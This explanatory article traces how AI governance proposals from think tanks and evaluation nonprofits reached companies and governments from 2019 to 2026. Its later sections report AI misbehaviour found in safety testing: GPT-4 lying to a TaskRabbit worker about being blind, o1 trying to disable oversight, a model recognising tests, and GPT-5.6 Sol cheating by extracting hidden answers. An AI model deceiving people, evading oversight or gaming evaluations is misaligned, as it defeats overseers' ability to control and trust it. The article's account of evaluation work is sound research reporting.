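# AI governance ideas from think tanks and evaluation nonprofits, and their adoption by AI companies and governments, 2019 to 2026

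## Who proposes AI rules, and what counts as adoption

AI governance consists of the rules, company policies and public institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Companies and governments wrote the rules and policies now in force, but many of the ideas first appeared in papers from university centres, think tanks, nonprofit testing organisations and campaign groups. These ideas include a duty to report very large training runs, identity checks on cloud-computing customers, government institutes that test models, and outside audits of developers' safety practices. An idea's originator is the person or organisation that first set it out in a form others could adopt.

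Reading old papers is usually enough to identify who first proposed a rule, but it is much harder to tell whether the proposal made any difference. The company or legislature may already have been moving in that direction, and groups that propose rules have a reason to exaggerate their influence because their donors like to hear about success.

### Frontier models, training compute and capability evaluations

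A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a model that counted as frontier in 2023 no longer does in 2026. Rule-makers therefore need a way to identify the frontier models in a given year. Two common criteria are the amount of computation used to train a model and its test results.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). During training, computers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, over and over until the output fits the training data better. For language models a common rule of thumb is:

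training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is a figure of this kind above which a law imposes a duty on every model. Developers can estimate before training whether a model will exceed the threshold, which is a large part of the appeal. The drawback is that compute is only a rough indicator of what the finished model can do.

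A capability evaluation tests that directly. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of tying safeguards to such tests, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. He asks whether a model could stand in for an expert adviser to a novice who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal experiment would give reasonably talented people with no relevant training some basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. That would be too dangerous to run. A milder version has participants do laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work, with a harmless substitute for the pathogen, but this is still slow and expensive.

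Testers can also have a human expert play the part of a future model. Participants consult the expert over a chat channel, and the transcripts show where advice helps most. Testers can then turn those moments into quick automated questions for a real model. The simplest approach is to ask the model about chemistry and biology, and most evaluations were of this kind when Karnofsky wrote.

The cheap tests are easier than the real task, so they are informative mainly when a model fails. A model that does badly on textbook questions probably cannot coach a weapon-maker, but one that does well may not be able to either. A high score may only reflect memorised answers, and a model that fails may succeed with better prompts, further training or extra tools. To address some of these problems, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, in which developers act when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is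 near, without waiting until it is clearly present. As models improve, fewer of them fail the easy tests, so the tests can no longer be used to rule out danger. That may be happening sooner than specialists expected. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions a forecasting study in which language models had already passed capability marks that experts had not expected until after 2030.

Evaluations matter for governance because a rule can depend on their results. An if-then commitment is a promise to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability, and to delay if they are not. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks, and it usually contains such promises. Third-party evaluation is testing by an organisation other than the developer. An external audit is broader, in that an outsider checks whether the developer's safety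 claims and practices meet a stated standard, and may do so without testing the model.

### The organisations and their funders

Academic and policy centres mostly produce papers, data and briefings, and they train people who go on to work in government and industry. GovAI, a research centre in London, has studied how outsiders could check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and has forecast how many models will pass various compute thresholds. It also gives companies feedback on their frameworks. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, with support from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with Open Philanthropy as its main funder, and says its funding for 2019 to 2025 totalled more than $100 million. CSET's *Funding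 Policy* lists far smaller amounts from the AI industry: between $1 million and $10 million from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, less than $200,000 each from Apple and Microsoft, and less than $15,000 from Nvidia.

RAND is a much bigger institution, with revenue of $469.7 million in fiscal year 2025. About 71% of that came from US federal agencies and less than 1% from the private sector, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. RAND says it chooses topics largely in response to requests from clients and grantmakers. Its AI centre is a partial exception and doesn't fit the usual picture of RAND as a government contractor well. Donors support much of the research there, and RAND describes that work as independently initiated.

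Carnegie's technology programme has had a more mixed set of backers. The undated list in Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs* includes Amazon Web Services, Facebook and Microsoft, as well as foundations and four foreign ministries. In Britain, the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 and still funds it. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our funders* names three other bodies that also provide money. The institute studies how data and AI affect people and society. Nuffield Foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)* lists incentives for managing AI risks among the institute's aims for 2025 to 2028.

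CSET and RAND both say that they do not advocate particular policies, though CSET allows its researchers to assess which actions would promote security. Carnegie takes no institutional positions, according to the notice beneath a paper by Cooper, Cryst and colleagues (2025). "Carnegie proposed it" is therefore usually an imprecise way of saying that one or more named people proposed it in work that Carnegie published.

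Testing organisations produce measurements. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, formerly ARC Evals) studies what AI agents can do on a computer and whether developers could lose control of them, and it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It relies on donations. METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* also rules out donations from employees of frontier developers. But it accepts a significant amount of free model use from those developers and could not do much of its work without their cooperation. It also receives some government money, from the UK's AI Security Institute as a funder and from the European AI Office for technical assistance.

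Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's public release. Apollo did its early work under a nonprofit sponsor, so the many accounts that call it a nonprofit are right about that period. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* lists one of its grants, for $2.18 million. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It has raised money from investors and is building products to monitor AI agents.

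Advocacy groups openly call for specific laws. The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, well over half of it on grants to other charities. Its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, and it refuses money from governments, Big Tech and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, according to the institute's *Finances*. Encode is a small team that works on individual bills. It takes money from foundations and individuals, including the Future of Life Institute, but not from corporations.

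The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is harder to classify because its *About us* page lists research and field-building alongside advocacy. The separate Center for AI Safety Action Fund handles policy campaigning under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, which gives nonprofits wide freedom to lobby. Open Philanthropy, which also funded GovAI, CSET, Carnegie's programme and Apollo, paid for part of CAIS's early growth. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a final grant of $1.87 million, which its *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023* (2023) describes as about a year of operating support.

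### Five steps of adoption

"Adopted" can mean anything from a paragraph in a company policy to a fine. A scale of five steps separates the cases.

| Step | What has happened | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Company practice | A developer does the thing, or writes it into its own policy | The developer alone |
| 2. Public pledge | Companies promise it to a government or to the public | The companies, at some cost to their reputation |
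| 3. Proposed rule | A legislator, ministry or agency has put forward a text | The sponsors, a hostile vote or a veto |
| 4. Binding law | A statute, regulation or government order obliges companies to comply | The body that made it, a later government or a court |
| 5. Enforced law | An authority has used the law against a particular company | As for binding law |

Having a policy is easy to confuse with pledging to adopt one, because a company's policy is also a kind of promise. In 2024 Karnofsky pointed to three developers, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had already published fairly detailed frameworks with if-then commitments. Sixteen companies had announced that they intended to have similar frameworks by a summit in France in 2025.

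Ideas need not go through the steps in order, though some originators hoped theirs would. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023, presented if-then policies as a first step that cautious developers could take on their own. Companies would try the policies and fix the details, and their experience would later inform industry standards, third-party audits and regulation. METR said it did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

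California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to be open about their safety measures, seems to have followed that path. In a California State Senate press release, Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, speaking for herself, described the bill as building on companies' voluntary commitments. Other ideas become proposed rules without first being company practice. Some are adopted and later reversed, as when a new government withdraws its predecessor's order.

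A binding statute counts as enforced here only once an authority has used it, for instance by demanding documents from a named company, ordering it to change something or fining it. Until then it stays at the fourth step, even if its penalties are large on paper.

The scale measures how much force stands behind an idea, not how much of the idea survived. An idea with several parts can be on several steps at once. METR wanted a good policy to include limits on capability, protections, evaluation procedures, a planned response that includes pausing, and accountability. If a law required developers to publish a policy but let them set their own limits and never required a pause, publication would be binding law, while pausing would still be company practice at best.

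### Three questions about influence

**Did the proposal come before the adopter's own plans?** If a company was already doing something when a think tank recommended it, the think tank was describing the practice rather than originating it. Publication dates are the natural evidence of which came first, but they can easily mislead, because a written proposal may come out after private conversations about it have started, as METR's did in 2023. METR disclosed at the start of that text that it had already been consulting several parties about such policies, and a footnote points to public discussion of the same idea by Anthropic, a British minister and a California state senator.

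**Is there a documented route from the proposer to the adopter?** The best evidence is shared text, especially an odd phrase or number that appears in both documents. Testimony, a formal advisory role, or a move by the proposal's writer to a job with the adopter is also good evidence. Karnofsky's primer offers weaker evidence. He writes that he had spent his time on private discussion, including encouraging companies to adopt if-then commitments. That establishes contact, but it cannot show what the companies would have done without it.

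Groups' claims about their own successes need sorting in the same way. Encode says it "formally sponsored" SB 53. Other people can check that claim, because in California a bill's sponsor is an outside group with a recognised role. Encode also says it "helped pass" frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois, which may well be true but could mean anything from drafting clauses to organising a letter. Citations are even weaker evidence of influence. CSET has pointed out that White House and Senate committee reports cite its research, but officials also cite papers to support decisions they have already made.

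**Was there another source that would have produced the measure anyway?** This question rarely has a firm answer because it concerns what would have happened without the proposal. Older industries are the first place to look. Banks had to verify their customers' identities long before anyone suggested that cloud providers should, and Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. An official who knew those systems might have borrowed from them directly. The measure might also have come from a rival proposal, pressure after an accident or a company's commercial interests. It helps to check whether the same measure appeared in places where the proposer had no contacts, and whether it contains details found in no older source.

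An invented case shows how the answers can differ. In March, a nonprofit called the Harbour Institute publishes a paper proposing that AI developers log every serious malfunction and send the log to a regulator within ten days. In November, after the institute's lawyer has testified at a hearing, a state legislator introduces a bill with the same duty and deadline and two sentences from the paper. The largest developer has already kept such logs for two years, and the state already requires chemical plants to report malfunctions, though within thirty days.

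The Harbour Institute's paper came before the bill but after the company had started keeping logs, so the institute cannot take credit for the logs. The paper's route into the bill is about as well documented as such influence ever is. But given the chemical-plant rule, the legislator could probably have come up with a reporting duty without help. The institute can take credit only for the ten-day deadline, the wording and perhaps the timing. Its influence was real, but much smaller than "the institute's proposal became a bill" would suggest.

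## 2019 to 2022: early proposals and the first change to the EU's draft law

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was keeping to its own. In April 2020 *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ten ways to make this easier to check. Its 59 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google, Intel, RAND and CSET, and some of them had developed the first ideas at a workshop in April 2019.

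### Ten ways to check a developer's claims

When a company says that its model is safe or keeps users' data private, most of the evidence is inside the company. There are good reasons to keep some of it confidential, such as protecting trade secrets and personal data and preventing misuse of the system, but they also suit a company that wants to avoid scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues drew a comparison with flying, where passengers' trust depends on the technology, laws and institutions behind the aircraft and very little on the manufacturer's publicity. Competitors also have difficulty checking each other's claims, and a developer that can't tell whether its rivals are being careful has a reason to cut corners itself.

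"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" called on developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements specific enough that evidence could count for or against them. Its four recommendations about institutions include third-party audits, red teams and bounties. Auditors would check a developer's claims against confidential material, so the developer would not have to publish it. One suggestion for funding the audits was a regulatory market, in which a government sets the required outcomes and private bodies compete to oversee companies. Red teams would attack a developer's systems to find weaknesses before others could. Bounties would reward outsiders who report bias or safety flaws, as software firms already pay for reports of security bugs.

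The paper also proposed that developers share accounts of AI incidents. Companies have a reason not to, since reporting an incident would embarrass them while mainly helping others learn from it. The paper suggested that a neutral body could collect reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names. This would add private cases to the public ones that volunteers were gathering for the new AI Incident Database.

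Three recommendations concern software. Audit trails record how developers designed, trained and ran a system. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces its outputs, though the authors warned that a clear but wrong explanation could lead people to trust an untrustworthy model. Privacy-preserving machine learning protects the personal data in a training set. One technique, differential privacy, adds statistical noise. The authors illustrated it with a survey in which each person flips a coin to decide whether to answer honestly or let a second flip choose the answer. Each answer reveals little about the person who gave it, but the noise largely cancels out over many answers.

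The last three recommendations concern hardware. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects data and programs even from an attacker who controls the rest of the machine. iPhones already had one for face recognition, but specialised AI chips did not. In a test the paper cites, training a small image model inside an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. Exact measurement of training compute would help auditors notice when a company had more computing power than its reported work required. Public funding for academic computing would let researchers with no financial stake rerun the companies' experiments. Outside its ten recommendations, the paper also notes that cloud providers already verify their customers and could extend those checks to cover the misuse of AI.

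| Recommendation in 2020 | Furthest step by 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. A task force on third-party auditing | Binding law at state level in the US, for some form of outside audit |
| 2. Red teaming | Binding law in the EU, for the most capable general-purpose models |
| 3. Bias and safety bounties | Company practice at a few developers |
| 4. Sharing of AI incidents | Binding law in the EU, for the most capable general-purpose models |
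| 5. Standards for audit trails | Binding law on paper: the EU requires logs from high-risk systems, but has delayed the duty |
| 6. Interpretability research | Company practice at several large developers |
| 7. Privacy-preserving tools | Company practice, as in 2020 |
| 8. Security features in AI chips | Company practice, for instance in Nvidia's chips since the H100 |
| 9. Detailed compute accounting | Binding law in a rougher form, through compute thresholds |
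| 10. Computing power for academics | Outside the scale, since it asks governments to spend money; the US and UK both do |

Risto Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the EU duties on red teaming and incidents belong to the AI Act's rules for models that pose systemic risk. Uuk heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, which lobbied for such rules.

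The table probably makes the 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues look more influential than it was. The paper acknowledged that some of its mechanisms already existed and only needed extending, and a growing number of company labs had red teams by then. Lawmakers also went further than the paper proposed. It called for companies to share incidents voluntarily and treated a legal duty as something governments might eventually consider. It expressly did not advocate a general requirement to report compute in full.

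They also expected their toolbox to be insufficient without regulation, because nobody has to check a claim just because it can be checked, and the people a false claim harms may lack the power to do anything about it. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) again argued for rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims. It concluded that no reliable mechanism yet existed for confirming those claims independently, according to the summary in Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing*.

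### A plan for governments to measure AI

In August 2021, Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, which set out a plan for them to do so. Clark, one of the 2020 co-authors, had by then moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. The paper argued that technologies such as facial recognition and deepfakes had caught officials off guard even though researchers had spent well over a decade developing the underlying methods. Governments have inflation figures for managing the economy, but for AI they mostly convened experts, which was slow and haphazard.

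The plan distinguishes measurement, which reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial face-analysis systems performed differently depending on gender and skin type. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and also found significant demographic differences. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run tests like these continuously on AI products in use.

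They also wanted governments to follow research by counting papers and tracking benchmark scores, dataset sizes and the compute used for large models. Comparing measures would provide some of the most useful information. For example, researchers had made harder versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures for testing image recognition, with misleading photographs or with cartoons and sculptures. If scores rise on the standard version but not on the harder ones, systems are becoming more capable without becoming equally robust. Governments could also assess how mature AI was in particular fields, such as medical diagnosis or cyberattacks.

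Whittlestone and Clark proposed that government staff set the questions and keep control of the core data and tools, while universities and companies did some of the specialised work under contract. This would build expertise inside government and make officials more likely to use the results. A modest version would need only a few teams in existing agencies, while an ambitious one might need a new department. They recommended starting with small pilots for officials who had a specific question, because they saw an obvious risk of creating a measurement body with no connection to the people making decisions.

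Governments could use the results to check whether products complied with regulations, publish rankings similar to energy-efficiency labels, direct research funding and compare their strengths with those of other countries. Since more compute tends to produce a more capable language model, knowing who was using large amounts of it could also give governments early warning of who might soon release a powerful model.

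In a footnote to their plan, Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information, so in most cases officials would have tested what any customer could buy. That would not have revealed much about a model before its release. Later proposals would give officials more information. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), for example, called for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, because a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Monitoring of everyday use is also patchy. The Ada Lovelace Institute has pointed out that most governments do not know whether their courts or utility companies use AI.

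Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments ignored their advice, companies would release harmful products that governments had no tools to deal with, surprises would lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking", and industry would pay for measurement schemes that suited its own interests. The last prediction has come true only in part, since METR, for one, takes no money from AI companies. The prediction about lawmaking was soon tested in the EU.

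### How general-purpose AI entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission drafts EU laws. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the elected Parliament then each decide on amendments before negotiators agree on a final text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft based duties on what a system was for, so software for screening job applicants would face strict rules but a spam filter would not. The draft had no chapter on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can serve many purposes. A company that built a recruitment tool on someone else's language model would itself be responsible for complying.

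The Future of Life Institute opened its Brussels office in mid-2021. Its first submission to the consultation on the EU's draft AI Act, the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), is dated 4 August. According to Uuk, the institute and others warned in the consultation that the draft did not address general-purpose AI.

The Council's first move was to exempt general-purpose AI systems. On 29 November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a new Article 52a, under which putting such a system on the market would not in itself trigger any duty (Open Future, *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, 2021). Uuk calls the Slovenian draft the earliest hint that these systems might need their own treatment.

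The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published in March, addressed general-purpose systems first. By 1 May, the institute had published a separate paper on them, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). The institute argued that the Act should cover these systems by default because software spreads to new uses much faster than the EU can pass laws. It also wanted their creators to share responsibility for safety with European companies, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022). *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* cites a warning from another group, ALLAI, that leaving these systems out could hold back innovation.

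On 13 May 2022 France, which by then held the EU Council presidency, deleted the article Slovenia had proposed. France replaced it with duties on general-purpose systems that might be used as high-risk systems or as parts of them, as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) shows. Czechia took over the presidency in July and proposed applying all the high-risk obligations to such systems, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

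OpenAI representatives met Commission officials in June, and in September the company sent a white paper arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to The Verge Today's *Openai lobbied eu ai act artificial intelligence regulations*. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) describes a letter of 25 October in which ten civil society groups asked for duties on the providers of general-purpose systems.

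The Council of the EU adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position covered general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out later, after an impact assessment, how the high-risk rules would apply, as Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) explains. France had drafted the main idea more than six months before the vote, so the idea was not a reaction to ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) could give the impression that it was, because its account begins with a proposal "just after the launch", which is the right date for the formal vote but not for France's draft.

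The product had a much bigger effect on Parliament, which had not yet settled its position. In June 2023 Parliament proposed separate rules for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The duties now applied to the model itself and included risk management and cybersecurity. Negotiators combined the two positions in December 2023. Under the final law, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also supply technical documentation, unless the model is open-source and without systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and attack-test them, protect them against cyberattack, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

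ChatGPT therefore cannot explain why general-purpose AI entered the draft, and the Future of Life Institute may not explain it either. The institute raised the issue nine months before France acted, so it could have influenced the change. But its dedicated paper came out only twelve days before the French text, probably too late to have prompted it. France justified the change as "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain" (Council of the EU, 2022). The institute had made a similar argument, but anyone who had thought about suppliers and their customers might have done the same. French officials could also have spotted the gap themselves, since GPT-3 had been around since 2020.

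Kai Zenner, an adviser to a centre-right member of Parliament working on the Act, described the institute's staff as pragmatic people with legal and technical expertise, according to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico report. His comment is good evidence that people in Parliament listened to the institute, but little evidence of whether the French presidency did.

The separate and stricter rules for models probably came more from the political pressure ChatGPT created than from the early campaign. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's principal drafter of the Act, has said that the sudden arrival of general-purpose AI created "enormous time pressure", according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. Whittlestone and Clark had predicted something close to this, although the monitoring they proposed might not have prevented it. Even Uuk, who has an incentive to stress his own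 institute's foresight, says that ChatGPT made the gap politically impossible to ignore. Parliament would probably have written some rule for these models in 2023 even if nobody had lobbied in 2021, but the early campaign may have helped to put an article in the draft that others could strengthen.

### Why most early proposals found no taker

Many of the 2020 recommendations were for companies to take costly steps voluntarily. Only one, on academic computing, was addressed directly to governments, and the one on auditing was addressed to "a coalition of stakeholders" that did not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues also mentioned the windfall clause in a footnote. It was a promise to give away much of any extremely large profits, and companies had even less reason to accept it.

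The proposals were also unfinished. Brundage and colleagues admitted that nobody had yet established techniques or best practices for auditing AI systems. Whittlestone and Clark put off detailed recommendations until they had talked to policymakers. Neither paper contained legislative text that a minister could have put before a parliament in 2021.

Political demand was also weak. The problems Whittlestone and Clark listed in 2021 were facial recognition, deepfakes, biased systems and online radicalisation, and a government could tackle each with a rule about a particular use. Few voters or ministers had tried a general-purpose model before ChatGPT, so a rule about the models themselves would have seemed remote.

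Proposals to regulate general-purpose AI had an advantage over the other ideas because the EU was already considering a draft AI law. Campaigners could ask for a change to a specific text, and member governments had to take a position on it whether or not they found the subject urgent.

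## 2022 to 2026: outside testing of models, from GPT-4 to evaluators placed inside companies

Unlike most of the early proposals, outside testing could start as soon as one developer agreed to share an unreleased model. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and was released in March 2023. The company recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers in areas from chemistry to disinformation. They included ARC Evals (now METR), then a team at a small nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

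### The test of GPT-4

ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4, running on a rented server with nobody supervising it, could earn money, set up copies of itself and avoid being shut down. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, calls this a speculative risk that might become real with sufficiently advanced systems.

A language model only produces text, so ARC wrote a simple program that let GPT-4 act. GPT-4 could write code for the program to run, reason in writing about its next step, and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then gave it tasks that a self-sufficient model might need to do. These included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces, and hiring people on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

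ARC gave GPT-4 a lot of help during testing. It had no tool for browsing the web, so a researcher clicked and typed according to the model's instructions. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Beth Barnes explained that her team sometimes chose the best of several outputs or corrected facts the model had made up. This was a substitute for fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task), which ARC had no means of doing. The team wanted to estimate what GPT-4 might be able to do once someone had fixed its more superficial faults.

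In an episode that became famous, a TaskRabbit worker who was solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) for GPT-4 asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment. The system card's account is five bullet points long and ends with the worker providing the results. METR's *The TaskRabbit example* adds details that make the episode look less impressive. The prompt had told GPT-4 to hire a human and had supplied a TaskRabbit account, a fake name and a debit card. When GPT-4 got stuck and planned to pass a CAPTCHA to a copy of itself, the researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker could solve it. GPT-4 came up with the false excuse itself, but the CAPTCHA had timed out by the time it submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the run there.

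ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing so. But ARC had tested only early versions. The final version could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems, both of which were relevant to why the earlier versions had failed. According to the system card, a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

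Later in 2023, ARC published a fuller account of its methods in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The researchers no longer helped models that got stuck. They built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks, but the agents could complete only the easiest. They still warned that the tests could not rule out danger from the next generation of models unless developers also ran tests partway through training. Barnes wanted testing before a developer built a much larger model, because using a model inside the company could be almost as risky as releasing it.

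### Whether a model can cause harm, and whether it would

Two months after GPT-4's release, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) set out a general case for such tests. The 21 researchers who wrote it included Whittlestone and Clark, and their employers included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, GovAI and ARC. The paper focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It separated two questions that earlier discussions had often conflated. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could cause that much harm, while alignment evaluations test whether it has a tendency to.

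Their list of nine dangerous capabilities includes cyberattacks, deception, acquiring weapons and self-copying, which ARC had tested. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. A developer that still wanted to release such a model would need very strong safeguards against misuse and very strong evidence that the model would behave as intended.

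The rule puts capability first because tendencies are harder to test. A model's statement that it doesn't object to a shutdown is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent one. Testers would have to check its behaviour across a huge range of situations, including some they had not thought of. Barnes made a similar argument about GPT-4. Its refusals were not much of an obstacle, and she would not have trusted them even if they had been. The rule gets less useful as models improve. Once every frontier model has some of the nine capabilities, safety depends entirely on safeguards and alignment tests, which nobody knows how to do well.

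Shevlane and colleagues wanted the results to affect decisions. Bad results could lead a developer to delay or pause training, and regulators could set a minimum time for testing before release. They warned that developers might train models to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen had designed cars to pass emissions checks, and suggested that testers keep some tests private to make this harder. They also warned that a model that could recognise a test might behave well only during the test, and that companies might trust good results too much and release a risky model.

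The practice predates the paper, which cites ARC's work on GPT-4 as an example. The paper contributed the distinction between a model's capabilities and its tendencies, and a plan for where tests should fit into a company's decisions.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts probe new models for weaknesses before release, and to publish reports on the models' abilities and limitations. They also promised to protect unreleased models from theft, reward people who found flaws, and mark AI-generated content.

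The text listed biological, chemical and cyber risks as subjects for testing, along with models' capacity to "self-replicate". The public reports were also supposed to cover dangerous capabilities. Self-replication was an unusual subject for a government document in 2023, and its inclusion very probably goes back to ARC's test. ARC need not have persuaded the White House, though, because the companies could easily have brought the idea themselves. OpenAI had already published ARC's result, and three of the seven companies employed people who had co-written the Shevlane paper.

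This turned outside testing from a company practice into a public pledge, but the pledge applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. It did not specify who the outside testers should be, how much time they should have or what access they needed, and it did not require companies to act on bad results.

### Days or weeks to test a model

System cards became the usual place to report outside tests. METR tested how well models could work on their own, and SecureBio, another nonprofit, tested models' knowledge of biology. Government institutes also ran tests, including the joint American and British test described in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. In Apollo's tests for scheming, a model gets a goal and simulated office files, then comes across a reason to deceive the people in charge. When Apollo led OpenAI's o1 to believe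 it would be shut down for pursuing its goal and that nobody was watching, o1 tried to disable its oversight in 5% of runs.

Outside testing covered some companies more than others. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 model reports made in partnership with a developer between March 2023 and September 2026, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Three more reports, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement.

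Testers often had little time. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen, who compiled them from company and evaluator reports with the help of an AI model and then spot-checked them. Many companies did not disclose how long testing lasted, so the list may not be typical.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Time available |
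|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, starting four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
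| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Less than the 12 days between first access and release |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests. Only GPT-5's testers had close to that much time. Theirs was also the longest documented access to any recent model on miclchen's list, so there is no clear trend towards more time.

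Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a deadline spoiling a test. In Apollo's first trials, the model often said it was probably being tested. Apollo thought that learning much about the model's real tendencies would require new experiments and a significant amount of time. It declined to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model anyway.

More testing time before release would fix only part of this problem. In January 2025 METR argued that pre-deployment testing was not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released to the public. Barnes had made much the same point in 2023.

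### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had more access than ARC had to GPT-4 three years earlier. METR had the final version of the model, which ARC never had for GPT-4, and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR does not list fine-tuning, which Barnes had called really important, among the things OpenAI provided.

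Testers also faced a different problem from before, because GPT-4 had needed human help to recover from trivial mistakes, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

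METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still judged that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's main conclusion therefore relied partly on the developer's own results, even though it had far better access than in 2023.

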